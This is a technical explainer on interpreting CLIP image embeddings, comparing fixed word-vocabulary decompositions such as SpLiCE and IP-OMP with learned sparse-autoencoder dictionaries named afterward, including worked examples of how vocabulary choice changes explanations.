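# Explaining CLIP image embeddings: fixed word vocabularies versus learned sparse dictionaries

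## CLIP embeddings and the idea of a sparse dictionary

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase or sentence into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called CLIP embeddings. Because the two encoders were trained together, a program can compare the embeddings of a picture and a phrase to measure how well they match. Image search and image classification rely on this, and according to *Sparse CLIP* (2026), CLIP has arguably become the default vision component of large language models that accept pictures.

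The individual coordinates of a CLIP image embedding seldom match anything a person would name, so looking at its 512 numbers doesn't show whether a classifier recognized a camel by its shape or by the desert behind it. Researchers have tried to make embeddings readable by rewriting each one as a weighted sum of a few named directions, such as "camel" and "desert", plus a remainder. They disagree about where the directions should come from. Some take them from a list of words chosen before looking at any images, while others use an algorithm to find directions in a large collection of image embeddings and look for names afterward.

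### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with their captions. Training works through the pairs in batches. For a batch of N pairs, the encoders produce N image vectors x₁, …, x_N and N text vectors y₁, …, y_N, and the software scales every vector to length 1. It then computes the cosine similarity of each image with each caption. For vectors of length 1 this is just the sum of the products of their coordinates: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. The result is an N × N table in which N entries belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to wrong ones. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the former and lower the latter. For image i the loss is

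−log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption among the N candidates. A second term does the same for each caption among the N images, and training minimizes the average of the two terms. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in cosine similarity affect these probabilities. CLIP learns τ along with its other parameters, and its value starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01 (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*). The loss depends only on angles between vectors, so it doesn't push individual coordinates to have their own meanings.

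The same comparison can classify images without further training. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat", and the text encoder embeds each. The program computes the cosine between the image embedding and each sentence embedding, then picks the class with the highest cosine. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labeled examples of the task. In 2021 the best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Each class sentence in effect supplies the weights of a linear classifier, an interpretation that *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) develops.

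*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports low cosines between image and text embeddings, from about 0.10 to 0.30. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the mean was 0.15, and nine scores in ten fell between 0.11 and 0.19. Small differences can still decide the prediction because CLIP divides the scores by a low temperature, 0.01. If one class scores 0.25 and another 0.22, the gap of 0.03 becomes 3, and the first class is e³, or about 20, times as probable. An approximate copy of an embedding can therefore change the prediction even if it is close to the original. A much larger error can have no effect on the prediction if it lies in directions on which the class sentences do not differ.

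### Writing an embedding as a sum of atoms

Both camps write the embedding in the same form:

z ≈ Dw

Here z is the embedding, a list of d numbers. D is the dictionary, a table whose n columns are directions in CLIP's space, called atoms. The code w is a list of n weights, one per atom, so Dw is w₁ times the first atom plus w₂ times the second, and so on. The residual, z − Dw, is what the sum misses. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trace this weighted-sum form to sparse coding, a theory from 1990s computational neuroscience that modeled sensory input as a sum of a few elements from a large stock.

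These dictionaries are overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than the embedding has dimensions. SpLiCE, the fixed-vocabulary method from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024), uses 15,000 atoms for a space of 512 dimensions. One reason for using more atoms than dimensions is that pictures can show far more than 512 kinds of thing. Another is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can hold more concepts than it has dimensions. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) explains that this works if the concepts lie along directions that are almost at right angles and only a few concepts are active at once. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but it has room for many more that are almost at right angles.

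With an overcomplete dictionary, the equation has more than one solution. For example, a two-dimensional space might have three atoms: (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "beach", and (0.71, 0.71) for "dog on a beach". The embedding (1, 1) can then be written in at least four ways: as one "dog" plus one "beach"; as 1.41 times "dog on a beach"; as half a "dog", half a "beach" and 0.71 times "dog on a beach"; or as two "dogs" plus two "beaches" minus 1.41 times "dog on a beach". All four codes rebuild the embedding perfectly, but each would give a different explanation. With 512 equations and 15,000 unknowns, there are at least 14,488 independent ways to change the code without changing the sum.

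Two restrictions narrow the choice of weights. Sparsity requires most weights to be zero and is usually measured by L0, the number of nonzero weights. In the example, it selects the solution that uses only the atom "dog on a beach". Nonnegativity forbids negative weights, which rules out the solution that subtracts that atom.

The case for sparse codes and non-negative weights is mostly that they make explanations easier for people to understand. Bhalla and colleagues cite work in which users understood explanations best when they had fewer than 32 concepts, and linguistic studies in which people described an object with up to 20 properties. They recommend codes of about 10 to 30 atoms. They argue against negative weights because few concepts have an opposite. "Day" has "night", but minus "tiger" has no clear meaning. Even where antonyms exist, they found that the two embeddings are not negatives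 of each other in CLIP's space. Allowing negative weights brought the rebuilt embedding marginally closer to the original, but filled the code with concepts that were not in the picture. This seems a fair case for readable codes, but it is weaker evidence that CLIP builds its embeddings by adding up a couple of dozen concepts with positive weights.

Finding the sparsest code exactly would mean trying combinations of atoms, which is impractical with 15,000 of them. The usual substitute is to minimize ‖Dw − z‖² + λ‖w‖₁ over nonnegative w, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights. The penalty drives small weights to zero, and a larger λ gives a shorter code but a larger residual. Some ambiguity remains because words like "sofa" and "couch" point in almost the same direction, so swapping one for the other barely changes the objective.

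### Names first or names last

In a fixed-vocabulary decomposition, the columns of D are the text embeddings of a chosen list of words and phrases, such as "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party". Every atom therefore has a name in advance, and only w has to be found. In a learned dictionary, D has to be found too. An algorithm, now usually a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rebuilds embeddings from a few active units), fits the atoms and the codes together on a large set of image embeddings. The learned atoms have no names, so *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) gives each one the word whose text embedding is closest to it.

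Most of the disagreement between the camps follows from this difference. A word on a list may stand for something that CLIP does not detect, which is why Rao and colleagues reversed the order. A fitted atom does help rebuild real embeddings, but it may match no word well. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) also stress in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that many different dictionaries can rebuild the same data equally well, and that reconstruction error cannot be used to identify which of them is meaningful. The atoms of a learned dictionary are therefore ambiguous, as the codes of a fixed vocabulary are.

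### The modality gap

CLIP places images and texts in two completely separate regions of its embedding space, which complicates using text embeddings to rebuild image embeddings. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 captioned photographs and found that the centers of the two regions were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. They called this separation the modality gap. Each region is a narrow cone. Two photographs picked at random had an average cosine of 0.47, well above the 0.10 to 0.30 typical of a picture and a phrase, so a photograph of a dog is usually closer to a photograph of a bus than to the words "a photo of a dog".

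Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues traced it to the random starting weights, which put the two encoders' outputs in different cones, and to a training loss that keeps them apart. Mager and colleagues gave two image encoders identical starting weights and fed them altered copies of the same handwritten digits. A gap still opened at low temperature, which suggests that the loss alone can create one. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to close the gap by shifting the two regions together after training could make CLIP perform worse. For decomposition, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from the image embeddings and the average concept embedding from the atoms, solve for the code, and add the average image embedding back. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General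 Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that image and text embeddings differ in geometry as well as position, and that this rules out fully reconstructing image embeddings from text atoms.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding up atoms makes sense only if concepts correspond to directions, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, such as language models that represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is so loose that hardly anything could refute it, and many researchers assume it to justify their tools.

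The evidence that CLIP embeddings are sums of concept vectors is decent but partial. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) reports that the embedding of a composite concept is often close to a sum of vectors for its parts. Bhalla and colleagues pasted two pictures onto one canvas and found that the embedding of the combined image was roughly the average of the two originals. The best weighted sum of the originals had a cosine of about 0.76 with the combined image's embedding. Part of that agreement arises because CLIP image embeddings lie in a narrow cone. If all photographs have a cosine of 0.47 with each other, the best weighted sum of two unrelated ones would have a cosine of about 0.55 with any third.

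In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested the hypothesis more strictly by checking whether the step from two to three is the same direction for dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres in 46 vision models. In CLIP, the steps within one type of image had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.74 with their common direction. Across types, the similarities fell to between 0.08 and 0.29, still above chance. One atom for "three" may therefore fit every kind of three poorly, and a learned dictionary might reasonably contain several.

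### The concept bottleneck model

A related approach builds named concepts into the classifier itself. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict human-specified concepts first and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone. One network graded arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 clinical variables such as bone spurs, and another identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes such as wing color. A radiologist can therefore overrule the "bone spur" score and see how the grade changes. Accuracy was slightly lower, with the best bird model misclassifying 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The original method needs concept labels on the training images, which are expensive. A sparse code over CLIP can take the place of these labels, with w as the list of concept scores and a linear classifier on top. However,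 a score may not measure the concept it is named after. Tests in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

Four questions separate fixed vocabularies from learned dictionaries in practice:

- How much of the embedding survives, both in closeness to the original (reconstruction fidelity) and in how often the rebuilt embedding leads to the same prediction (prediction faithfulness)?
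- How far does the choice of words limit what a method can report about an image?
- Do learned directions come out the same when someone repeats the training, and can people name them?
- If someone changes or deletes the weight of a named atom, does the output of whatever uses the embedding change as the name would lead one to expect?

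## The case for a vocabulary fixed in advance

Researchers who choose the words first argue that people already know how to read language. If every atom is the embedding of a word or short phrase, the code is an explanation as soon as the solver finds it. A sparse autoencoder's features have to be labeled after training, and the labels may be wrong. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) cite this separate labeling step as the limitation that a fixed dictionary removes. A fixed vocabulary also needs no training, and it describes every image in the same terms, so users can compare codes or average them over a dataset.

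Bhalla and colleagues used SpLiCE in this way on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts in the class "woman", while the only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They checked the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. On ImageNet, SpLiCE linked monarch butterflies to "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the butterfly pictures they checked did contain purple flowers. Anyone can check a word against the pictures in this way, which is perhaps the best practical argument for using words.

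The words still need some interpretation. The fifth most common concept for ImageNet's "face powder" class was "benefit", which makes sense only to someone who knows that Benefit is a cosmetics brand. For "kimono", the seventh was "doll", although every picture showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in its training captions. Choosing the words in advance guarantees that each atom has a name, but the atom's direction still comes from CLIP's text encoder and reflects how captions use the word.

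### Earlier methods with text atoms

The closest predecessor of SpLiCE is IP-OMP, which Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal (2023) introduced in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*. It is a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard signal-processing algorithm that picks atoms one at a time. The standard algorithm picks the atom that best matches the image embedding, refits the weights of all the chosen atoms, subtracts the fit, and repeats on the residual until it has as many atoms as the user wants. Before comparing a candidate with the residual, IP-OMP also removes the part of the candidate that the chosen atoms already cover and scales the rest to length 1, so it always picks the atom that reduces the error most. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derived this rule from information pursuit, a formal version of twenty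 questions in which the player always asks the most informative question. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, but according to *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025), IP-OMP still outperformed models based on the original information pursuit.

Unlike SpLiCE, IP-OMP takes its words from GPT-3. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reused lists that earlier researchers had made by asking this language model for the most important features of each class, so every classification task has its own vocabulary. IP-OMP also allows negative weights. For a photograph of a tiger, it gave positive weights to "black and white striped fur" and "prey animal" and negative weights to "salty flavor" and "witch". A linear classifier then predicts the class from the code. Finding ten atoms for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images took about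 six hours on one graphics card.

Bhalla and colleagues object to the negative weights, and their measurements support the objection. They embedded 71 pairs of opposites and found an average cosine of 0.72, or 0.14 after subtracting the average embedding. The cosine between a word and the same word preceded by "not" was even higher, at 0.87, or 0.61 after the same correction. In CLIP's space, "not salty" points in roughly the same direction as "salty", so a negative weight on "salty flavor" may improve the numerical fit, but a reader would misinterpret it.

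*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used text to describe parts of the image encoder instead of single images. The encoder's output is a sum of contributions from its layers, and much of it comes from attention heads, units that combine information from different places in the picture. For each head, an algorithm called TextSpan searches 3,498 sentences for the one whose direction in CLIP's embedding space accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction and repeats the search. The top sentences for one head described shapes, such as "A semicircular arch" and "An isosceles triangle", and those for another described colors. When the heads in the last four attention layers were restricted to the directions of 60 sentences each, CLIP's ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared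 with 75.25% for the unaltered model.

That result is less impressive than it looks. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rank of each head's weight matrix in this architecture as 64, so a head's output varies in at most 64 dimensions. Almost any 60 independent directions within that space would preserve most of what the head contributes, whatever their labels. Gandelsman and colleagues did find that the sentences beat random directions at every list size they tried. However, some heads had no clear theme, and one explanation they consider is that the pool lacked the right sentences.

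### SpLiCE step by step

Bhalla and colleagues took their vocabulary from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. They write that most variants of CLIP were trained on it. They removed captions with sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, then kept the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases. They wanted a list that would suit any task and not depend on the judgment of an expert or a language model. Choosing words by frequency can still let in misspellings and other noise, which made some explanations hard to read when Kamiya and colleagues built a 10,000-word list from the same captions.

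Two pruning rules reduce the overlap between entries. The first prevents any two entries from having a cosine similarity above 0.9, which removes the closest synonyms. The second drops a two-word phrase if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its two words' embeddings, since such a phrase adds little to the individual words.

The next step deals with the modality gap. In Bhalla and colleagues' measurements, two unrelated images had an average cosine of about 0.3, as did two unrelated captions, while the average for an image and a caption was close to zero. Adding text embeddings with positive weights can only produce vectors inside the cone of text embeddings, where no images lie. SpLiCE therefore centers each modality on its own average:

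z = σ(z_img − μ_img)  and  cⱼ = σ(g(wordⱼ) − μ_con)

Here g is the text encoder and σ scales a vector to length 1. The average image embedding, μ_img, comes from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and μ_con is the average over the vocabulary. Subtracting an average could throw away content, so Bhalla and colleagues decomposed μ_img and got words such as "flickr", "posed", "pics" and "last post", which describe online photographs in general rather than any particular subject.

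SpLiCE then solves the same penalized problem as before, with C as the dictionary of centered atoms and the penalty written as 2λ:

minimize ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with w ≥ 0

The solution is easy to check by hand because every atom with a positive weight has a dot product of exactly λ with the residual z − Cw, and every atom with zero weight has a dot product of at most λ. A word therefore has to match the embedding by a minimum amount to appear in the explanation. Bhalla and colleagues usually set λ at about 0.2 to 0.3, which gave codes of 5 to 20 words.

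The penalty also shrinks the weights, so Cw is too short. SpLiCE scales it back to length 1, adds μ_img and scales the sum to length 1 again. This recovers the direction of the centered embedding but not its original length. Kamiya and colleagues point out this loss in their own version. The effect is small. If pairs of images have an average cosine of 0.3, a centered embedding is typically about 0.84 long. Treating that length as 1 would still give a cosine of about 0.997 with the original embedding if the direction was right.

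### When a sparse decomposition should exist

Bhalla and colleagues also ask when an image embedding can be a short sum of word embeddings. They describe a scene by a list ω, which gives the amount of every concept in it, and by ε, which covers everything without semantic content. For images, ε includes camera orientation and lighting, and for text it includes the choice between synonyms. Four conditions are then sufficient:

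1. Each image or text contains only a few concepts, so most entries of ω are zero.
2. The embedding depends on ω and not on ε.
3. The embedding is linear in ω, so the contributions of separate concepts add up.
4. An image and a text with the same ω have the same embedding.

The proof starts by writing any ω as a weighted sum of single concepts. By condition 3, the image embedding is the same weighted sum of those concepts' embeddings. Condition 1 keeps the sum short, condition 2 makes it possible to ignore ε, and condition 4 allows text embeddings to replace image embeddings. The proof also needs a fifth condition, missing from the main list, that the text embedding of each concept is the embedding of an individual word. This condition fails for any concept that takes several words to name.

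None of the conditions holds exactly, and Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that they do. Condition 4 is false for raw CLIP embeddings because of the modality gap. After centering, the average cosine falls to zero for pairs of images, pairs of captions and mixed pairs. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as alignment, but any two sets of vectors would give nearly the same result once each had its own average subtracted. The result does not show that pictures of dogs end up where the word "dog" is, as condition 4 requires.

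Condition 2 conflicts with SpLiCE's own output. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that CLIP encodes perspective and lighting, because one photograph's code included "macro shot" and another's included "blackandwhite bw". They also think non-semantic content explains why the rebuilt embeddings classify images well but have low cosine similarity to the originals.

The most relevant numbers for condition 1 come from text. Kamiya and colleagues applied SpLiCE to class prompts that an algorithm had tuned to improve CLIP's accuracy. They needed about 450 words to reach a cosine similarity of 0.98, which they concede is not a concise explanation. Tuned prompts may be harder to describe than ordinary captions, but the modality gap can't explain why so many words were needed, since both the prompts and the atoms are text embeddings.

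Bhalla and colleagues consider condition 3 the most critical, and they tested it in their experiment with two pictures on one canvas, one in the top left quarter and the other in the bottom right. With ImageNet pictures, the weights that gave the cosine of 0.76 averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and two other image collections gave almost identical results. For pairs of captions joined end to end, the weights were 0.59 and 0.47 and the cosine was 0.88. Bhalla and colleagues interpret these results as preliminary evidence of linearity.

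This is weak evidence. At a cosine of 0.76, the two pictures account for 58% of the squared length of the combined embedding (0.76²), leaving 42% unexplained. For captions, the unexplained share is 23%. Part of the agreement also comes from the narrow cone that image embeddings occupy. At the average cosine of 0.3 that Bhalla and colleagues measured, the best weighted sum of two unrelated images would have a cosine of about 0.37 with a third. The weights near one half add little to the evidence. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3 have an average only 0.81 long, so a perfect fit to a third vector of length 1 would need weights of about 0.62, and the actual weights are lower because the fit is poor.

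The test also leaves out the harder cases. Its pictures sit in opposite corners of a canvas and don't overlap or interact, whereas SpLiCE needs "red" and "apple" to add up within a single object. CLIP did much worse on the number test by Sonthalia and colleagues, which comes closer to what condition 3 requires. In that test, the step from two to three pointed in different directions for dots and for fingers.

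### How one extra phrase changes the explanation

Even if all the conditions held, the explanation would depend on what else is in the vocabulary. For example, suppose the embedding is z = (0.8, 0.6), the atoms are "dog" = (1, 0) and "grass" = (0, 1), and λ = 0.1. Because the atoms are at right angles, the penalty takes 0.1 off each coordinate, and the code is 0.7 "dog" plus 0.5 "grass". The residual is (0.1, 0.1), and its dot product with each atom is 0.1, which equals λ, as the optimum requires for atoms in the code.

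If we add the atom "dog on grass" = (0.707, 0.707), its dot product with the old residual is 0.14, which is more than λ, so the old code is no longer the best one. The new solution is 0.79 "dog on grass" plus 0.14 "dog", and "grass" drops to zero. The residual is now (0.1, 0.04). Its dot product is 0.1 with both "dog" and "dog on grass" but only 0.04 with "grass", which is too little for "grass" to get any weight. The new code is better because its weights add up to 0.93 instead of 1.2. Both codes rebuild the direction of z with a cosine above 0.999. Someone counting how many pictures contain "grass" would now miss this one, even though the image is the same.

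SpLiCE's second pruning rule is a partial defense. It applies only to two-word phrases, but a two-word version of this atom, such as "grass dog", would have a cosine of 1 with the average of its words, and the rule would remove it. The worst phrase that could survive has a cosine of exactly 0.9 with that average. If the rest of its direction is at right angles to both words, it takes over much less of the explanation:

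| Vocabulary | "dog" | "grass" | phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| two words only | 0.70 | 0.50 | none |
| with a phrase exactly midway between them | 0.14 | 0 | 0.79 |
| with a phrase at the pruning limit | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The rule doesn't compare single words with combinations of other words. Bhalla and colleagues describe "lemon" as a shorter way to express "yellow" and "fruit", and suggest that this is why their codes contain so many nouns and so few adjectives. The code for a picture of a yellow lemon may well not include "yellow".

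Kamiya and colleagues encountered this ambiguity with a full vocabulary. They compared the codes of class prompts before and after tuning, and on average only 1.6 of the original top ten words stayed in the top ten. For a satellite-image class called "Annual Crop Land", "defend" and "baseman" replaced "farmland" and "crops". They warn that correlated words can replace one another in the solution, so some of the change may come from the decomposition rather than the prompts.

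Choosing atoms one at a time doesn't solve the problem. In the example, IP-OMP would first choose "dog on grass", leaving a residual of (0.1, −0.1). Either "dog" with a positive weight or "grass" with a negative weight would fit this residual equally well. If it chose "grass", the final code would be 1.13 "dog on grass" minus 0.2 "grass", which gives "grass" a negative weight even though the picture contains grass.

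Gentile and colleagues, who use SpLiCE's centering and nonnegative coefficients to describe directions in CLIP's weights, consider the opposite case, where the vocabulary lacks a phrase. If a direction stands for "a red apple" and the list has only "red" and "apple", picking the single closest entry loses half the meaning, while a sparse sum can report both. They also found that choosing words only for reconstruction can produce an incoherent set, so their algorithm gives a bonus to words that resemble those it has already chosen. For one direction, it chose "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors" and "scarlet reds". Such lists are easier to read, but the bonus would also make the algorithm less likely to choose "grass" after "dog", even if both were correct.

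### Which explanations people preferred

Bhalla and colleagues also asked people to compare SpLiCE with two earlier methods, IP-OMP and the label-free concept bottleneck model, which Oikarinen, Das and colleagues introduced in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). The label-free model also gets its concepts from GPT-3, then trains a sparse classifier on concept scores. Its explanations list the concepts that contributed most to the predicted class, including ones absent from the image. For a red-headed woodpecker, for example, the presence of "a red head" and the absence of "a rosy breast" both supported the correct prediction.

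Participants saw 20 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures that the models had classified correctly. Each picture came with explanations from two methods, each listing that method's six most important concepts. Participants judged which explanation was more relevant to the image, which was more relevant to the prediction, and which was more informative, using a five-point scale from strongly preferring one method to strongly preferring the other. They preferred SpLiCE to both rivals on relevance to the image and on informativeness (p < 0.01). On relevance to the prediction, SpLiCE's advantage was significant only against IP-OMP.

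This pattern fits the methods' purposes. SpLiCE describes the image without reference to any class, so it should do well when people are asked whether the words match the picture. The label-free model explains a classification, and SpLiCE had no clear lead over it when people were asked about that. People can judge whether a list of words suits a photograph without being able to tell whether CLIP's embedding depends on those words. All three methods in the study used concepts named in advance. Bhalla and colleagues did not include a sparse autoencoder, so the results don't show whether people would prefer SpLiCE's words to names assigned to learned directions.

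## The case for learning the dictionary first and naming it afterward

Researchers who favor learned dictionaries argue that the directions should come from CLIP's embeddings, because a list written in advance can include concepts the network doesn't detect and omit concepts it does use. Rao and colleagues make this argument mainly against concept bottleneck models that take their concepts from a language model, since CLIP may not be able to recognize the concepts the language model generates. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that lists written by language models for a collection of skin-lesion photographs included "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report", which did not appear in the data.

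Concepts omitted from a fixed vocabulary are harder to notice, because nobody knows what to look for. De Santis and colleagues cite work in which other researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. If a vision model has learned a useful concept that has no common name, a list of common words won't contain it.

This argument is weaker against SpLiCE than against word lists from a language model. SpLiCE's 15,000 words and phrases come from real captions, so most of them probably describe something in CLIP's training data. But a word can be common in captions without matching a direction that image embeddings share, and SpLiCE's solver will use any word that improves the fit.

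### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an embedding z into a code w, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate embedding ẑ:

w = ReLU(E(z − b) + c)

ẑ = Dw + b

The encoder first subtracts b, a vector near the center of the embeddings, much as SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding. The matrix E has one row per latent. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with the centered embedding, then adds that latent's constant from c, which works as a threshold. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so no weight is negative and, after training, many are zero. The decoder multiplies each atom, a column of D, by its weight, sums the results and adds b back. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) puts the usual number of latents at anywhere from twice to more than 100 times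 the length of the embedding.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize the average of this loss over a large set of images:

‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖w‖₁

SpLiCE makes the same trade-off between squared error and the sum of the weights, but it adjusts only w, while training here also adjusts the dictionary. This training needs no labels or captions because each embedding is its own target.

The penalty encourages atoms to line up with recurring content. Suppose many photographs share a component that points halfway between two perpendicular atoms. Rebuilding one unit of it from those atoms takes a weight of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, while an atom pointing in the same direction as the component needs a weight of 1. Over millions of images, training therefore favors atoms for frequent patterns. The loss doesn't require these patterns to be ones people have names for, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.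 It also favors an atom for "dog on grass" if dogs often appear on grass, so a learned dictionary can hide the grass in a picture, as an extra phrase did in SpLiCE.

The length of the atoms also needs a limit, because doubling every atom and halving every weight would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore keep every atom at length 1.

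### What the TopK and Matryoshka variants fix

As in SpLiCE, the L1 penalty makes the weights too small. It also controls sparsity only indirectly, so researchers have to try several values of λ to get the number of active latents they want.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the squared error. TopK removes the shrinkage caused by the penalty and lets the user choose the number of active latents directly. In tests on OpenAI's language models, it also gave closer reconstructions than ReLU with an L1 penalty at the same sparsity.

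Large autoencoders often waste much of their dictionary on dead latents. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines these as dictionary elements that never activate on any input. A latent that always outputs zero normally gets no training signal, so it tends to stay dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They then set each latent's initial encoder row equal to its decoder atom and added a second loss that trains dead latents to rebuild what the active ones miss. With these changes, only 7% of the latents in a 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead.

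A dictionary can reconstruct embeddings better at a given sparsity without explaining them better. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large autoencoder could give every possible embedding its own atom and reconstruct it perfectly with one active latent. This code would explain nothing about the embedding, even though it would be as sparse as possible.

TopK also uses the same k for every input, whether the picture shows an empty sky or a crowded market. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, train at several sizes at once, but the name covers two different designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) nests the dictionary itself. A small group of latents must reconstruct the input on its own, as must a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. This design targets feature absorption, in which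 a general latent such as "punctuation mark" fails to activate on commas because a more specific "comma" latent activates instead. On an artificial dataset with known features, a standard autoencoder showed absorption but the nested one did not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting also substantially reduced absorption in a real language model, though it did not solve all the problems of sparse autoencoders.

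For CLIP, Zaigrajew and colleagues nested the number of active latents instead. During training, their program ranks the latents by activation for each image and rebuilds the embedding from the top 64, then from the top 128, and so on up to all 6,144. The loss is a weighted sum of the errors:

Σᵢ αᵢ‖z − ẑᵢ‖²

Equal weights αᵢ favor accurate reconstruction, and larger weights on the short codes favor sparsity. After training, the model drops the TopK step and keeps only ReLU, so the number of active latents can vary from image to image. Fewer than 1% of the latents were dead, compared with about 5% for TopK. However, this design never requires a fixed group of latents to reconstruct the embedding by itself, so the evidence about absorption in language models doesn't automatically apply to it.

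The codes also have many more active latents than "sparse" suggests. On ImageNet, the sparser of the two versions explained 99.3% of the variance but left about 1,050 latents active per image, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding itself. A user can look at only the strongest few latents, but the 99.3% figure applies to the whole code, which is too long for anyone to read.

### One training run or one optimization per image

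SpLiCE needs no training, but it solves a new optimization problem for every image. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained first, after which it produces each code in a single forward pass.

The autoencoder needs less computation when there are many images. With 512-dimensional embeddings and 4,096 latents, its encoder performs about 2 million multiplications per image. Comparing one embedding with SpLiCE's 15,000 atoms takes about 7.7 million, and an iterative solver typically has to repeat work of that size. Training takes modest computation by current standards. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders on one graphics card, with 30 passes over the embeddings of CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images. But each version of CLIP needs its own autoencoder, and repeating the training may produce different atoms. SpLiCE can keep the same word list when CLIP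 changes and recompute only the embeddings.

The fast encoder may also miss the best code its dictionary allows, because it applies the same linear map and threshold to every image without comparing alternative codes. In principle, users could freeze a set of learned atoms and run SpLiCE's solver on them, which would keep the learned directions but give up the speed.

### The Discover-then-Name method

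Rao and colleagues built their concept bottleneck model in three steps. They first trained a sparse autoencoder with ReLU and an L1 penalty on CLIP embeddings of the CC3M images. For the version of CLIP based on ResNet-50, an older image network, each embedding has 1,024 numbers and the autoencoder has 8,192 latents. They trained for 200 passes over the data and restarted unresponsive latents every tenth pass.

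They then named the latents using the 20,000 most frequent English words. For latent j with atom dⱼ, the name is the word v whose text embedding g(v) has the highest cosine similarity to the atom:

nameⱼ = argmaxᵥ cos(dⱼ, g(v))

If only latent j is active, the decoder's output is a multiple of dⱼ, and the formula finds the word that CLIP would match most closely to that output. The comparison requires no language model and very little computation. It was not obvious that this would work, because the autoencoder had learned only from image embeddings and CLIP keeps images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space. Rao and colleagues were surprised by how well the atoms matched words. The latent named "asleep", for example, responded to sleeping animals of several species.

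Finally, they trained a linear classifier on the latents for each of four datasets, keeping the autoencoder and the names fixed. The explanations are weighted lists of words. For two pictures of junkyards, "corrosion" contributed most to the prediction in both, followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other, which matched the pictures. For a glacier, the list included "alps" and "everest". These places resemble the scene but aren't in the picture, so a reader has to treat some names as associations.

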